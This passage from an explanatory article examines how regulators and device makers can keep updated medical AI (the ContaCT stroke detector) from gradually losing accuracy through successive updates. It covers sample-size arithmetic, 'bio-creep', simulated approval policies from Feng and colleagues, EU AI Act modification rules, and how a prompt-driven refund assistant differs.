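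The statute doesn't mention rollback. It lets the FDA require notification if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan, and the FDA's quality rules require makers to correct faults. A careful maker would write a rollback rule into the protocol, with a trigger for rolling back and a test that the old version still runs. The version the FDA first authorised is a natural fallback because it had to be safe without the planned changes, although new scanners or different patients could make it less accurate than it was.

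Users also need to know that the device can change. The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan, and that makers tell users about each update, for example through a version history. If a hospital notices more missed strokes, it can check whether the increase began with an update.

### Why makers want wide margins

It takes many patients to show that a new version is almost as good as the old one. Suppose the maker runs both versions on the same scans. The number of patients with a blockage that it needs is about

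n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of those patients on whom the versions disagree, and m is the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity. The constants are the same as for the finance agent. In this test, they give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, and a version whose sensitivity is m lower a 5% chance.

If the versions disagree on 6% of patients, a 2-point margin requires about 930 patients with a blockage. If only one scan in ten shows a blockage, the maker has to collect about 9,300 scans. A 5-point margin requires only about 150 such patients, but it allows larger losses.

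### How small losses add up

As with ESCROW's successive runs, permitted losses compound if the maker compares each update only with the one before. If the limit is 2% and 20 updates in a row lose the full amount, the share of the original performance that remains is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

ContaCT's sensitivity would fall from 87% to 58%, even though every update had stayed within the limit. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one accepted.

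The worst case, losing the full allowed amount 20 times, is unlikely because a good test usually rejects an update that loses that much. Updates with smaller losses pass more often. In the test with 930 patients and a 2-point margin, an update that truly lowers sensitivity by 1 point passes about a third of the time. If the maker proposes 20 such updates, about seven will pass and together lower sensitivity by about 7 points.

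Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this risk before the law on change plans existed. They considered a rule that accepts an update if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than 5 points. The rule lets a maker exchange a little specificity for better sensitivity, which the maker may want to do, but a series of such exchanges can make both measures worse.

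Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 79%. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Both updates satisfy the rule, yet both measures are now 77.75%. After 20 updates in this alternating pattern, both would be 66.5%.

A maker could cause this without meaning to, for example by simplifying its model or repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues also point out that makers can profit from changes that don't help patients, because competitors struggle to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

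### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the proposed updates got gradually worse through exchanges like those above. In another, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten periods.

| Policy | When it accepts an update | Final sensitivity, proposals getting worse | Final sensitivity, proposals rising and falling |
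|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Always | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | If acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | If acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | If acceptable compared with every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but the limit rises with each proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

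When each update was compared only with the latest version, small losses in performance accumulated, a problem called bio-creep. After about nine accepted updates, sensitivity was 7.3 points lower than the unchanged model's, and specificity had fallen by a similar amount.

Comparing updates only with the first version prevented that decline but failed in the second simulation. Once a model has improved by 10 points, a replacement can lose all 10 and still pass a comparison with the original. The Baseline policy approved more than 40 updates, many of which undid earlier gains.

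Using both the first and the latest version as references is better than using either alone, but it still allows performance to decline gradually. Suppose sensitivity rises from 70% to 80%, and the margin is 5 points. Later updates could lower it in small steps to 65% before they failed the comparison with the first version. BAC and BABR address this by comparing the candidate with every version approved so far, including the best one, which would raise the lowest acceptable sensitivity in this example to 75%.

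More comparisons don't make a bad approval more likely, because the candidate has to pass them all. The policies compare the candidate with the oldest version first and stop at the first failure, so each comparison can use the same significance level.

Both policies also limit errors over a series of updates. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window below a set limit, so unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget, its budget recovers as old tests leave the window. BABR allows more bad approvals when the maker has proved more real improvements. It doesn't count approvals alone, because a maker could collect those by switching back and forth between two similar models.

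These safeguards delay good updates. In a simulation where the model kept learning from new patients, every policy that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when the policy accepted everything, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC and BABR. For a maker whose updates nearly always help, this delay could harm patients more than bio-creep would.

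All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Feng and colleagues designed the first two to provoke errors. The results show how each policy can fail, but not how often real devices get worse.

When a manufacturer seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with an updated one, US law requires the comparison to use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of products from drifting through changes that the FDA never reviewed separately. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

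When a device is updated, the plan's acceptance criteria determine which version the update is compared with. A criterion such as "no more than 2% below the current version" permits bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates. The maker could prevent this by adding an absolute minimum, such as 85% sensitivity, and a comparison with the best version so far.

### When the patients change

BAC and BABR can fail if the ranking of the models changes over time. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average than the current model but better in some periods. BAC sometimes approved one of these updates during a good period. At the end of the simulation, average sensitivity was 63.3% under BAC, compared with 77.3% for the model that never changed. The gap averaged only 2.5 points over the whole simulation, but patients treated at the end would have faced the 14-point gap.

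Performance can vary without causing this problem. When all the models got better and worse together, a bad update still looked bad in every period, and BAC kept its errors low. The problem arises when old test results no longer predict which version is better now. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that error control of this kind holds only if the data keep the same distribution.

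Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that a fully automatic policy may not be the best solution, and that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years while an automatic policy handles the updates in between. At each review, the experts could test the original, the best earlier version and the current one on recent patients, and choose a new reference if the old ones no longer suit the device's current patients.

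### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

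The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exemption may be narrower than the American one. The FDA's guidance explicitly covers manual updates, but it is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" in the European sense if engineers retrain its model every quarter and release each version by hand.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

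| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties under the AI Act.

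A type of device already on the European market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Because such a device has never been assessed under the AI Act, its maker can't have had any changes approved in an assessment. On a plain reading, the exemption for predetermined changes therefore wouldn't cover it, and a significant design change would make all the duties apply at once.

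### How a general assistant differs

A medical classifier is easier to control in this way than the refund assistant. ContaCT has one task, and its maker can measure the result with two numbers. The refund assistant handles late orders, refunds, complaints and unexpected requests, and one new line in its prompt can affect all of them. Its operator can list the kinds of change that are allowed, such as new wording or a different number of retrieved documents, but can't list every effect to test.

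Medical devices also tend to have clearer correct answers. Specialists can examine a scan and decide whether an artery is blocked, while judging a refund conversation may require an LLM, which can itself drift. But the correct answer can take time to learn. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that its maker checks against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. The test result can also affect whether a patient sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis at all.

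Slow releases give people time to notice a decline. A device maker that releases an update every quarter takes five years to make 20 changes, while a controller that revises a prompt every week takes less than five months. At that rate, the refund assistant could lose a third of its performance before the company's first annual review.

Comparing a candidate with every earlier version also costs more for an agent than for a classifier. Running ten old classifiers on a set of scans is cheap, but running ten old agents on 200 cases would cost about $3,500 at the finance agent's price. An operator could save most of that by comparing the candidate with only the first version and the best one. The operator should also record both versions' results on a fixed set of cases, in case a provider retires the model behind either one.
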